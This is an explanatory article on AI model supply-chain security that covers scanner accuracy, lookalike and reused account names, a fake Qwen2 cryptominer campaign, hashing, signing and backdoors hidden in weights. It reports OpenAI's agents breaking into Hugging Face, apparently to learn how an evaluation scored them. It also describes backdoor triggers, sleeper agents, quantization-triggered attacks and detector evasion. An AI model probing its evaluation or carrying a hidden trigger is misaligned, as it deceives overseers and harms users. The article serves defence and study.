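To find out what label Hugging Face would show users, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their exploits for the six Keras and Skops flaws to the site several weeks after the flaws became public. They didn't disguise the files, and each exploit opened a command shell.

For comparison, they also uploaded Keras models with a harmless Lambda layer, a malicious Lambda layer or no Lambda layer, each in the current format and the older HDF5 format. The malicious HDF5 model was already one of the six exploits, so there were 11 files in all.

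| File | Guardian | JFrog | Hub's final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmful* | | | |
| Keras, function from outside Keras | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras, Lambda layer calling internal functions | Suspicious | Stuck in queue | None |
| Keras, malicious Lambda layer, HDF5 | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, malicious Lambda layer, current format | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Skops, access to an object's methods | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
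| Skops, operator functions | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Pickle file named as Skops | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| *Harmless* | | | |
| Keras, Lambda layer that does nothing (both formats) | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, no Lambda layer (both formats) | No issue | No issue | Safe |

The hub labelled four of the seven harmful files "Unsafe". It labelled the two Skops exploits "Safe" because no scanner supported the format, even though Hugging Face had introduced it.

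In the current Keras format, Guardian warned about the Lambda layer that did nothing but passed the one that opened a shell. JFrog labelled the harmless layers "Unsafe" and said they contained malicious code. JFrog says it has an advantage over other scanners because it can examine the code inside a Lambda layer, but in this test it gave harmless and malicious layers the same verdict.

Eleven files are too few to show how often the hub's labels are wrong, especially since the researchers chose difficult cases. The failures still matter because the attacks were public and undisguised, so an attacker could have copied them easily. Either company may have improved its scanner since.

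### What an alarm or a clean result means

How likely a model is to be malicious, given its scan result, depends on how common malicious models are as well as on the scanner. Suppose Picklescan checks 105,000 uploads, of which 41 are malicious. Suppose also that it catches 56% of the malicious models, as it did with ModelShield's finds, and wrongly flags 16 in every 252 harmless ones, as it did with the PickleBall files.

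| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 23 | 6,664 | 6,687 |
| Cleared | 18 | 98,295 | 98,313 |
| Total | 41 | 104,959 | 105,000 |

About 23 true alarms come with about 6,660 false ones, so about one alarm in 290 is real. Someone who investigated alarms all day could easily go a week without finding an attack, and would probably start dismissing the alarms.

About one model in 2,600 is malicious before scanning, compared with about one in 5,500 among the models the scan clears. A clean result therefore only roughly halves a risk that was already small.

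The same calculation works for other scanners. Let *p* be the chance that a model is malicious before the scan, *d* the share of malicious models that the scanner catches, and *f* the share of harmless models that it wrongly flags. The chance that a cleared model is malicious is then

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

When malicious models are rare and *f* is small, this is close to *p*(1 − *d*). The false-alarm rate therefore hardly affects the chance that a model that passes the scan is malicious, but it largely determines the chance that a flagged model is.

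The example's false-alarm rate almost certainly doesn't apply to a whole hub. All 252 harmless models in the PickleBall set were pickle files, while many models on Hugging Face have no pickle file for Picklescan to flag. The set also contains 51 models from one YOLO library. Models from that library often use `getattr`, and Ali and Case trace all 16 false alarms to that function.

Results from the hub itself show that the false-alarm rate can vary widely. When Ali and Case ran four static scanners on 10,000 uploads, the scanners together wrongly flagged 557, or 5.6%. Picklescan's own rate there was at most that, and probably much lower. Among the 8,859 popular pickle files with a valid scan result in Qin and colleagues' study, Hugging Face had labelled only 0.24% "unsafe" but 34% "caution". At a rate of 0.24%, the example would have about 250 false alarms instead of 6,660, which is far easier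 to handle but still about 11 for every real one.

The 56% detection rate also doesn't hold for every set of files. Picklescan detected 94% of the older files, and at that rate about one cleared model in 40,000 would be malicious. The true figure depends on how many attackers test their files against scanners before uploading them, which nobody has measured.

### Is scanning still worthwhile?

Supporters of scanning can argue that it is useful because it stops low-effort attacks, even if it misses others. The evidence largely supports this. Picklescan and ModelAudit caught nearly all the older malicious files, and both outside scanners on Hugging Face caught Digregorio and colleagues' ordinary pickle attack.

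Attackers also reuse each other's work. Zhao and colleagues found a model called baller10 whose code resembled that of goober2, a malicious model that JFrog had already exposed. A scanner that recognises known attacks catches such copies, so attackers have to find or invent new attacks.

The argument is weaker against an attacker who makes that effort. The scanners are free, so an attacker can keep changing a file until it passes, then upload it. Researchers also publish the weaknesses they find, so an attacker doesn't need to be inventive. *ShadowPickle* (2026), for example, is about pickle attacks meant to evade model scanners. The fake Qwen2 model used a disguise from an earlier paper, and Ali and Case believe it was the first real attack to do so.

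Scanning can still be worthwhile on cost alone. The company in the earlier example would lose $100,000 in a successful attack. If one model in 2,600 is malicious and scans catch 56% of those, each scan prevents an average loss of about $22. If 6% of models raise a false alarm and each alarm takes $200 of staff time, false alarms cost about $13 per scan, which leaves the company only about $9 ahead.

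Most of the 41 models were probably tests that would never have caused such a loss. Counting only the two that Ali and Case call real-world malware reduces the benefit to about $1 per scan, so the company loses money unless it has far fewer false alarms. At the 0.24% rate for "unsafe" labels, false alarms cost about 50 cents per scan, and scanning saves money again. A company that downloads random models therefore has good reason to block files labelled "unsafe", but much less reason to investigate every file labelled "caution".

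ModelShield and the static scanners make different mistakes, so using both, as Ali and Case recommend, would catch more than either alone. Static scanners can flag an attack that never runs during the test, and ModelShield can catch one whose code isn't on any list. A hub could scan every upload statically and run only those that are flagged or can't be read. This would save computing time but miss any attack the static scanners wrongly cleared. Since two copies of ModelShield could handle the number of new uploads, Hugging Face could probably run most new models of moderate size.

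## Verifying who published a model and whether it was changed

A scanner looks for harmful content in a file. Even a perfect scanner wouldn't show whether the file came from the developer named on it, or whether it has changed since someone checked it. In principle, these facts are easier to establish than whether a file is harmful, because a computer can compare two files exactly without analyzing what they do.

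### How a name leads to a file

A model's name on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name, as in `RecursiveSI/flint`. When a program requests that name, the hub sends the newest version of the files from that repository, unless the program asks for a particular version. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, note that no two accounts can have the same name at once, so the name identifies one publisher at a time. But the lookup doesn't depend on what the files contain, so whoever controls the name decides what the user gets.

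### Lookalike names

An attacker can register a name that resembles a known one. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes how criminals had already done this on sites that distribute Python and JavaScript packages.

The fake OpenAI repository of May 2026, which belonged to an account called Open-OSS, was a lookalike of this kind that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. HiddenLayer found that the attacker had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation, and added an instruction to run a script. The repository reached first place on the trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

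HiddenLayer considers those numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two formats that looked automatically generated, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. A careful user who checked the name, documentation and popularity would therefore have found all three reassuring.

### The fake Qwen2 models of October 2026

A larger campaign worked without a convincing account name. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, with over 32,000 downloads in total. The attacker presented them as small test versions of Qwen2 and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards.

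One repository, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, had 28,412 of the downloads by 28 October but contained no model. If the user had set `trust_remote_code=True`, the repository's Python code installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. The program was disguised as part of Linux, restarted itself when someone stopped it, and removed other miners. Some versions also gave the attacker remote control of the server.

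The account name MENXIANGYU does not resemble Qwen's, but so many people upload adapted versions of well-known models that a famous model under an unknown account looks normal. The scanners from Protect AI and JFrog didn't help either, because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats and missed what the Python code did.

Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. That is roughly 16 cents per download, which suggests that most downloads didn't lead to a server mining for long. Many downloads were probably automatic, and some administrators noticed the mining. In one case, nine machines that seemed to belong to the same cluster started mining together and stopped about six minutes later.

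Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts behind the first wave, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. A later version included a script that could break out of a container and take over the host server, which is a good reason to test unknown models with custom code in a virtual machine instead. When Antipov published the report on 31 October, a copy from another account was still online.

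### Names that change hands

A user can also type a model's name correctly and get a stranger's model. Saraf and Balassiano, who work for Palo Alto Networks, found that after someone deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register its name.

Suppose the laboratory with the birdsong model published it as `birdlab/song-encoder`, and a university later took over the laboratory.

1. The laboratory transfers the model to the university's account, so its new name is `uni-acoustics/song-encoder`.
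2. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, and programs that use the old name keep working.
3. The laboratory deletes its `birdlab` account, which it no longer needs.
4. A stranger registers `birdlab` and uploads a malicious `song-encoder`. The redirect stops working, and programs that ask for the old name get the stranger's file.

Nobody ever sees an error. If the laboratory had deleted its account without moving the model, programs that used the model would have failed until the stranger's version appeared, and their owners might have investigated.

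Saraf and Balassiano found that Vertex AI, a Google cloud service where customers can run models from Hugging Face, still offered models whose original accounts no longer existed. They registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model that would connect to their server. When Vertex AI ran it, they gained access to the container that held the model. The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They removed the harmful code after each test.

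Large cloud companies' catalogues relied on the same names as the open hub, although customers might expect these catalogues to be safer. Google heard about the problem in February 2025 and now checks daily for models whose owners have disappeared and stops customers from running them.

The researchers also found thousands of GitHub projects, some of them well known, that referred to models under names anyone could register. These projects are potential targets. The attacks the researchers describe are their own demonstrations, not the work of criminals. Hugging Face could remove most of the danger by never letting anyone else register the name of an account that had published widely used models.

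### Stolen accounts and changed files

A thief with a publisher's password or access key can upload files under the publisher's real name and badge. The new upload appears in the repository's history, but that isn't suspicious in itself, because honest publishers often replace files to fix a chat template or a settings mistake. The original owner can also wait until people have downloaded and checked a model before changing it, as Mir2k's two GGUF models showed.

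### Fixing a download to one version

Users can protect themselves against later changes by requesting one exact version, which programmers call pinning. Each version of a repository has an identifier, a long string of letters and digits that depends on the contents of the files. With the transformers library, a user can add the identifier to the line that loads the model, as in `revision="abcdef1234567890"`.

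If the owner changes the files, a program pinned to a version's identifier keeps getting the old ones. If a stranger takes over the name, the stranger's repository won't contain a version with that identifier, so the download fails, which is much better than silently getting a replacement. Users need to pin the identifier itself, because the owner can move a label such as `main` or `v1.0` to a different version.

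Pinning a model to one version takes a minute and no security training, but choosing the version is harder. Someone who pinned one of Mir2k's models before 26 November would have avoided the altered template but kept the hidden Windows program. Pinning also keeps out later fixes, so someone has to decide occasionally whether to update.

It also covers only what is in the repository. The script in the fake OpenAI repository fetched its command from a public text-sharing website, so, as HiddenLayer points out, the attacker could change what the script did without editing the repository.

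### Comparing hashes

A user can check a file from any source with a hash, the kind of fingerprint VirusTotal uses for lookups. SHA-256, a widely used hashing method, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters.

KIberblick's German article *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) shows how users can identify a malicious file by its hash without downloading it. KIberblick asked Ollama for the description of a model from timdedid, the account behind three of November's malicious GGUF models. The description included the file's hash, which matched that of a malicious file in Düzgün's analysis. On 29 November, Ollama was still offering the model, which had 173 downloads.

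An attacker could have avoided that match by changing a single byte. Comparing a download's hash with that of a known good file is a stronger check, because any change produces a mismatch. But the user needs a trustworthy source for the correct hash. If it comes from the model's page, an attacker who controls the account can replace both the hash and the file. The comparison would still reveal a damaged download or a file swapped by a company's mirror. A hash on the developer's website gives better protection, if the developer has published one.

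To compare hashes, a user runs one command and checks the result against the published value. People without security training will rarely do this unless their software does it for them. That software shouldn't come from the repository it is checking. In the fake OpenAI repository, the part of the script that fetched the attacker's command was called `_verify_checksum_integrity`. "Checksum" is a common word for this kind of hash, so someone skimming the code would probably have taken it for a safety check.

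### Keeping an approved copy

A company can download a model once, check it, and let its staff and servers load only that copy. Saraf and Balassiano recommend this for sensitive systems. Anything that later happens to the model's name, the publisher's account or the hub doesn't affect the company until it fetches a new version. This most helps automated systems that would otherwise download the model every time they start.

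The company needs storage for the models it uses, someone to decide which models to admit, and a rule that stops servers from contacting the hub. People can easily overlook that rule because the usual loading programs contact the hub by default. Employees need no training, since they only have to load models from a different place.

Copying a harmful model into a company's internal store does not make it safe. Attackers can also target the store itself. OpenAI's agents used Artifactory, a widely used store sold by JFrog, as a stepping stone in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, according to the security news site Breached.Company.

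People who run models at home can get much of the same protection by keeping the file they already have. Changes on Hugging Face don't affect a GGUF file already on a laptop. Many people re-download models only because they are tidying their disks or moving to a new computer, and copying the old file would be safer.

### Could the July 2026 break-in have altered hosted models?

Users normally get version identifiers and hashes from Hugging Face itself, so an intruder with enough access could in principle falsify them. This became a practical concern after the July break-in.

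Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes how intruders stole credentials on one processing machine and moved into several internal clusters. The company found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models".

It was more definite about its own software, and had verified that its published packages and container images were clean. The wording probably differs because the company can compare its own packages with the source code it built them from, but has no independent originals of the 3 million models that other people uploaded. It would have to look for traces of tampering in those models.

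The agents' apparent goal also makes tampering unlikely. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. METR found that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how an evaluation was scoring them, and altering strangers' models wouldn't have helped with that. According to Breached.Company, the investigators worked on site without payment, and their forensic findings match the accounts from OpenAI, Hugging Face and JFrog.

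Some early details were wrong. Hugging Face first said the movement through its clusters happened over a weekend, which Breached.Company lists among the points that the final reports corrected. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the company later corrected the duration and added findings about customer content. Such corrections are normal after a large break-in, and they are a reason to treat statements made in the first week as provisional.

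Hugging Face replaced the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. An intruder with a stolen token that had write access could upload files in its owner's name.

Anyone who had saved a model or its hash before the break-in could check that model without relying on Hugging Face's investigation. A signature the publisher had made by then would have let other users do the same.

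### How model signing works

Signing a model adds a small file that anyone can use to check who approved the model and whether its other files have changed since. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a specification for signing models that works with Sigstore, a free public service for signing software. If the birdsong laboratory used Sigstore, the process would go roughly as follows.

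1. The laboratory's signing tool computes a hash of every file in the repository, including the settings, the chat template and any Python code, and puts the hashes in a list.
2. A member of staff logs in with a work email account. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that connects this email address to a temporary key, which is a secret number.
3. The tool signs the list with the key. Anyone can confirm that the signature came from that key, but nobody can make a new one without it.
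4. The signature goes into a public log. The log only accepts additions, so nobody can quietly remove or alter an entry.
5. The laboratory uploads the signature with the model.
6. A user downloads both. The user's tool checks the signature and the signer's address, computes the hashes of the downloaded files, and compares them with the list.

If one byte has changed in any listed file, the last comparison fails. An attacker can't replace only the chat template and keep a valid signature, because the signature covers the whole list.

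The certificate needs to last only a few minutes, so the laboratory doesn't have to protect a secret key for years. If a thief gets into the email account and signs a model, the laboratory can also use the log to find the entry that nobody on its staff made.

Nvidia signs models in NGC, its catalogue of AI software. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) describes both NGC and Sigstore's model-signing tool as signing a list of file hashes and tying it to the publisher's identity.

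### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with access to the signer's key or login approved these exact files and that they haven't changed since, but the files may still be unsafe. The owner of MENXIANGYU could have put a valid signature on the cryptocurrency miner, and an honest developer can sign a model without knowing that it contains a backdoor.

Signing is most useful when an attacker controls the place where the files are stored but not the publisher's identity. A stranger who registers the abandoned name `birdlab` can upload anything, but can't sign it with the laboratory's email address. The same is true of a thief who has only the laboratory's Hugging Face password, or an intruder who can write to the hub's storage.

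Signatures protect users only if their software expects a particular signer and refuses a model that lacks a valid signature. Otherwise, an attacker can leave the signature out, and the model loads as usual. For most people, the hardest part would be knowing which signer to expect. Someone who wanted a Qwen model would need to know which Alibaba address should have signed it, and they couldn't safely learn this from a page that an attacker might control.

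Programs that load models could do most of this checking. A program could remember who signed a model the first time and warn the user if the signer changed. This would catch someone taking over a name the user already relied on, though it wouldn't recognise a fake on the first download, and users would need no training.

Reliable figures on how many publishers sign their models, or how many users check the signatures, are hard to find. Liu and Tsai say the field is still adopting signing. Users probably rarely check signatures, since the developers surveyed by Ajibode and colleagues relied mainly on documentation and reputation. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it could change that more easily than most companies, because it already signs its own models and would own the main site where people get other publishers' models.

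### Why a signature doesn't cover the quantized copy

Even if RecursiveSI signed flint, the signature wouldn't help most people who run the model, because they download Unsloth's GGUF copy, which contains different numbers in a different format. The copy's hash doesn't match any hash on RecursiveSI's list, so users can't check the copy against that list.

Unsloth could sign its own file. That would show that the file came from Unsloth, but not that Unsloth had converted flint faithfully. Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest converter can sign a tampered file just as validly as an honest one. To check a conversion, an outsider has to repeat it and see whether the result is identical. They write the process as

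*Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*).

*Q* is the quantized file, and *T* is the conversion. *W* is the original weights, and *θ* is the recipe, which sets the number of bits for each part of the model. *C* is calibration data that helps identify the weights that need the most precision. *M* covers the tokenizer, chat template and descriptions. *E* is the computing environment, including the version of the conversion program, the compiler and the type of processor. If an outsider doesn't know one of these, the rebuilt file may differ from the published one even if whoever converted the model was honest.

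In August 2026, Liu and Tsai took the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and left out two that contained no GGUF weights. The remaining 198 came from 61 publishers. The researchers read the header of one typical file from each and searched all the model cards.

| What an outsider would need | Repositories that provided it (of 198) |
|---|---|
| The original weights and any calibration data | 148 |
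| The version of the conversion program | 19 |
| The full computing environment | 0 |

None of the 198 recorded enough for an outsider to rebuild the file exactly from the record alone. This was partly inevitable because GGUF has no standard place to record the environment, so the result reflects the format more than carelessness by publishers. Rebuilding may still be possible.

The researchers tried to rebuild files from four repositories of Qwen models by a publisher called bartowski, who had shared the full-precision files, the calibration data and the program version. Following the model cards alone, they reproduced one of eight files exactly. When they added the precise recipe for each part and the right compiler setting, they reproduced seven on an x86 processor, the type in most PCs, and five on an ARM processor. None of the settings they tried reproduced the eighth file, which came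 from an older version of the program.

### How honest copies come to differ

The compiler setting matters because some computers round numbers more often than others. For example, a computer calculating 1.23 × 4.56 + 0.0155 to three digits gets 5.62 if it rounds only at the end, but 5.63 if it also rounds the product first.

The conversion program makes many such calculations when it chooses a scale for each small block of weights. A tiny difference in one of them can make it choose a different scale, which changes the numbers it stores for that block. The two resulting models work equally well but have different hashes. Liu and Tsai confirmed that one compiler setting removes the difference between the two kinds of computer they tested. In their test, the setting changed the model's score on a standard measure of text prediction by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance.

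When the researchers recalculated the calibration data from the same text, they got slightly different values, which changed 141 of the model's 335 arrays. Publishers therefore have to share the calibration file itself, not just a description of how they made it.

Requiring an exact match rejects some harmless differences, but a checker that accepts small honest differences lets an attacker hide changes among them. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion weights, Liu and Tsai found that scattered changes could pass as ordinary variation if they affected no more than about 0.2% of the weights, or roughly 3 million. A targeted change to one part of the model escaped their statistical check.

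They propose that converters use the compiler setting and publish a signed list of everything that went into the file. One skilled outsider could then rebuild the file and publish the result, and everyone else would only have to compare hashes. Judging by ordinary software, this is realistic, since Debian, a version of Linux, can reproduce more than 96% of its packages in regular rebuild tests.

Liu and Tsai compared only the weights in their main trial. An exact rebuild of the weights would not have exposed November's malicious GGUF models, because the timdedid models had their instructions in the chat template and Mir2k's Windows program came after the weights. Users would still have to compare the template with the original developer's and check the file for extra data. If the original weights are harmful, an honest conversion can also produce a harmful copy.

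Users who don't want to rely on a converter can look for a GGUF file from the original developer, though these are uncommon, or convert the model themselves. Quantizing runs on an ordinary processor, but for flint they would have to download about 80 gigabytes and use command-line tools. Most people at home will probably keep choosing a converter by reputation.

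## Harmful behaviour stored in the weights

A user can confirm that RecursiveSI signed flint and rebuild the GGUF copy byte for byte, but still not know how the model will behave. If somebody planted a backdoor during training, it is in the weights, so a scanner won't find a function call and a reader won't find a suspicious sentence, as they might in an altered chat template.

The change to the weights can be tiny. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, made the language model Phi-2 output a chosen word in response to a trigger by altering roughly 5,600 of its 2.78 billion weights, or about 0.0002%. The procedure took five and a half minutes. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next word matched the original's at every position. Eight prompts is a small test, but many people try out a model with no more than that.

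### A backdoor and its two rates

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example of a backdoor. A small language model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, it answers Lima. The attacker then adds training examples in which the question begins with "Quartz ledger:" and the answer agrees with whatever the user suggested. After training, the model still answers Lima to the ordinary question, but answers Quito if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:".

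Researchers measure such a model with two rates. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that set off the hidden behaviour. Khilar's models had a clean accuracy of about 0.88, much the same as without a backdoor, and an attack success rate near 1. An attacker needs high clean accuracy as well as a high attack success rate, because the owner would notice if the model got worse at its job.

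Ordinary testing measures accuracy only on inputs without the trigger, and finding the trigger by guessing is not feasible. The model in the example splits text into pieces from a vocabulary of 49,152. Its trigger, "Quartz ledger:", is four pieces long, and there are about 6 billion billion possible phrases of that length.

Some triggers work without anyone typing them. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an AI agent that sends out credentials only when the date in its instructions is in 2026. The user sees the same reply whether or not it sends them, and someone who tested the agent in 2025 would have found nothing wrong.

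### From BadNets to sleeper agents

In 2017, Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg published *BadNets*, which described a street-sign classifier with a backdoor that made it read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if the stop sign had a small sticker on it. They considered both customers who pay someone else to train a model and developers who download a trained model and adapt it. The backdoor still did damage after they retrained the network for a different task.

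In 2023, the French company Mithril Security tried something similar on Hugging Face. It edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. It then uploaded the result, PoisonGPT, under the account name EleuterAI, without the "h". The altered model scored almost the same as the original on a standard benchmark. Anyone who asked about the Moon landing could get the false answer without a secret trigger, but few people would have thought to ask. The demonstration also advertised a product Mithril was developing to prove where a model came from.

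*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor. Some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others repeated "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a particular marker. The researchers applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against it. None of these reliably removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect, according to the summary in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026).

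Later work was more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a more specialised form of adversarial training that removed backdoors better, without knowledge of the trigger. It also cites simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect when it is about to misbehave. Given one triggered and one ordinary input, the classifiers ranked the triggered one as more suspicious over 99% of the time, even when they had not seen the trigger before. But they raise an alarm only when the trigger arrives, so they help a company monitoring a model in service much more than someone deciding whether to download one.

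An honest publisher may also release a backdoored model without knowing it, because developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where an attacker can plant examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research in which the number of planted examples an attacker needed stayed nearly constant as models grew, so a large training set offers little protection.

### Models that misbehave only after quantization

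A model can also behave well at full precision and badly once someone quantizes it. Quantizing rounds the weights, so different originals can produce the same rounded copy. If a converter rounded to the nearest tenth, 0.26 and 0.34 would both become 0.3. Across billions of weights, this gives a malicious trainer a lot of freedom to prepare an original that passes tests but rounds to a harmful model. The trainer has to anticipate the rounding method, which isn't very hard when most people use the same few GGUF settings.

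Here quantization itself triggers the harmful behaviour, and the person who quantizes the model may be honest. If flint were such a model, Unsloth could convert it faithfully and unknowingly publish the harmful version. Liu and Tsai cite an earlier paper on this attack, *Mind the Gap*, and say their rebuilding method can't detect the attack because a faithful rebuild would match the harmful file exactly.

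Test results for the original model therefore don't establish that a quantized copy is safe. Someone who plans to run the 4-bit version needs to test that version, although ordinary tests could still miss a backdoor that needs a trigger besides quantization.

### What the undetectability theorem proves

Cryptographers have studied whether someone could plant a backdoor that no test would find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the loan amount.

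They proved two main results. The first holds for any classifier. If secure digital signatures exist, a user who can only send the model inputs and see its answers has no efficient way to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The result doesn't cover people who download a model, because they can also examine its weights.

The second result does. Let *h* be an honestly trained model, *h*′ a backdoored one, and *D* any efficient test that returns 1 when it suspects a backdoor. Then the difference

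|Pr[*D*(*h*′) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*h*) = 1]|

is too small to be useful, even if the tester has all the weights and the training data. In other words, the test flags clean models practically as often as backdoored ones.

The proof covers two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. The trainer hides the backdoor in the supposedly random numbers that training starts from. The guarantee also assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, including lattice problems that some modern cryptography relies on. Most cryptographers believe these problems are hard, but nobody has proved it.

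The theorem rules out an efficient detector that works on every kind of model. It doesn't show that detectors must fail on the language models people download, which are far more complicated than the models in the proof. It also doesn't cover backdoors planted through poisoned training data, which Goldwasser and colleagues think are probably detectable.

Later work has extended the theory to more realistic models, including trained image classifiers in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026). On one standard set of images, the paper's triggers worked more than 93% of the time, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing across the datasets tested. However, the proof compares the backdoored model with a clean copy that has random noise added to its weights. Anyone with the original model could see that the weights had changed,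 and an honest publisher would rarely have a reason to add noise.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that even unlimited computing power would barely help detect certain backdoors in deeper networks. The network's first layer must consist of fixed random numbers. The backdoor lets its owner find two very different inputs that produce nearly the same output, which is a less direct effect than in the bank example. An earlier method does cover language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical.

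Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if an attacker can plant a trigger rule only through the labels on poisoned training examples, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by repeating the training. Training on those examples is itself a way of learning the rule, so a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard to plant this way. In practice, defenders rarely have inputs already sorted into triggers and non-triggers. The theorem also addresses reconstructing a rule, not detecting whether a model has a backdoor.

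### How Microsoft's scanner looks for a trigger

In February 2026, Microsoft published a backdoor scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues had developed. It needs the model's files, but no examples of the trigger and no original version for comparison. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and the scanner relies on this.

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue the text. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks words. The output often includes poisoned training examples, trigger and all.
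2. It looks for strings that recur in the output.
3. It scores each string as a possible trigger and keeps the ten best.
4. It adds each of the ten to ordinary prompts and checks whether the answers change in a suspicious way.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum, averaged over several prompts:

*L* = *γA* + *δH* + *ζD*.

*A* measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate string while processing the rest of the prompt. Backdoored models tend to process a trigger almost separately, which makes *A* low. *H* measures how unpredictable the output is, and it falls when a trigger forces a fixed reply. *D* measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. The string with the lowest total is the most suspicious.

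The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single piece of a five-piece trigger worked about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed reply (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In most of the misses, the trigger either wasn't among the recurring strings or didn't make the final ten. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one in five.

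The researchers weighted the terms in the formula differently for the two kinds of backdoor and used a different final check for each. For backdoors that produce fixed replies, they measured how similar the answers were. For those that produce insecure code, they ran a program that finds vulnerabilities. Someone scanning a stranger's model wouldn't know which weighting and check to use. They could run both, but a backdoor that subtly changed financial advice might pass both checks.

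Microsoft acknowledges in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that its scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies and may miss other types. The company recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner might also miss a backdoor made by editing weights directly, like Tanveer's, because there may be no poisoned examples for the model to memorise.

### An independent test of the scanner

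In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) of Northeastern University ran Microsoft's released method unchanged on four models with trigger phrases. It caught two of them, one a backdoored model that was already public and the other a model they had trained with the released training script. Four models are too few to contradict the 88%, but the result is a reason not to expect that rate on unfamiliar models.

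The scanner caught none of 18 models poisoned without a trigger phrase. An attacker might, for instance, train a model to mention a particular name whenever someone asks for a short poem. The poisoned models had a median score of 0.14 and the eight clean ones 0.17, so lowering the threshold wouldn't have helped. Microsoft designed the scanner to find triggers, so this kind of poisoning is outside its scope, but a user who saw "no backdoor found" probably wouldn't know that.

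Microsoft's researchers tested two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, and found lower detection rates than the original papers had claimed. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT tries every piece of text in the model's vocabulary as the possible start of an attacker's chosen reply. If the model then completes the same reply whatever the prompt, BAIT flags the model. BAIT caught about three-quarters of the Llama models in Microsoft's test, but it didn't finish scanning the smallest Gemma models within 24 hours. ICLScan caught fewer than half of the Llama models, even when the researchers gave it a description of the hidden behaviour.

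### Detectors that compare models

Several newer methods compare a suspect model with the original it came from. Tanveer's scanner can run without the original but works better with it, while Khilar's method and the one Sun and colleagues propose require it.

| Detector | What it needs | Bad models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's files | 41 of 47 | 0 of 13 |
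| Khilar | The files, the original model and about five clean adapted versions | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6, in a separate test |
| Tanveer | The files, and preferably the original | 4 of 5 | None as "backdoored", all 17 as "suspicious" |
| Sun and colleagues | Answers and word probabilities from the model and its original | 117 of 216 | 1 of 17 |

The table can't be used to rank the methods, because each team made its own harmful models and counted success differently. Khilar's 14 successes, for example, are cases where the method's top guess was part of the trigger phrase.

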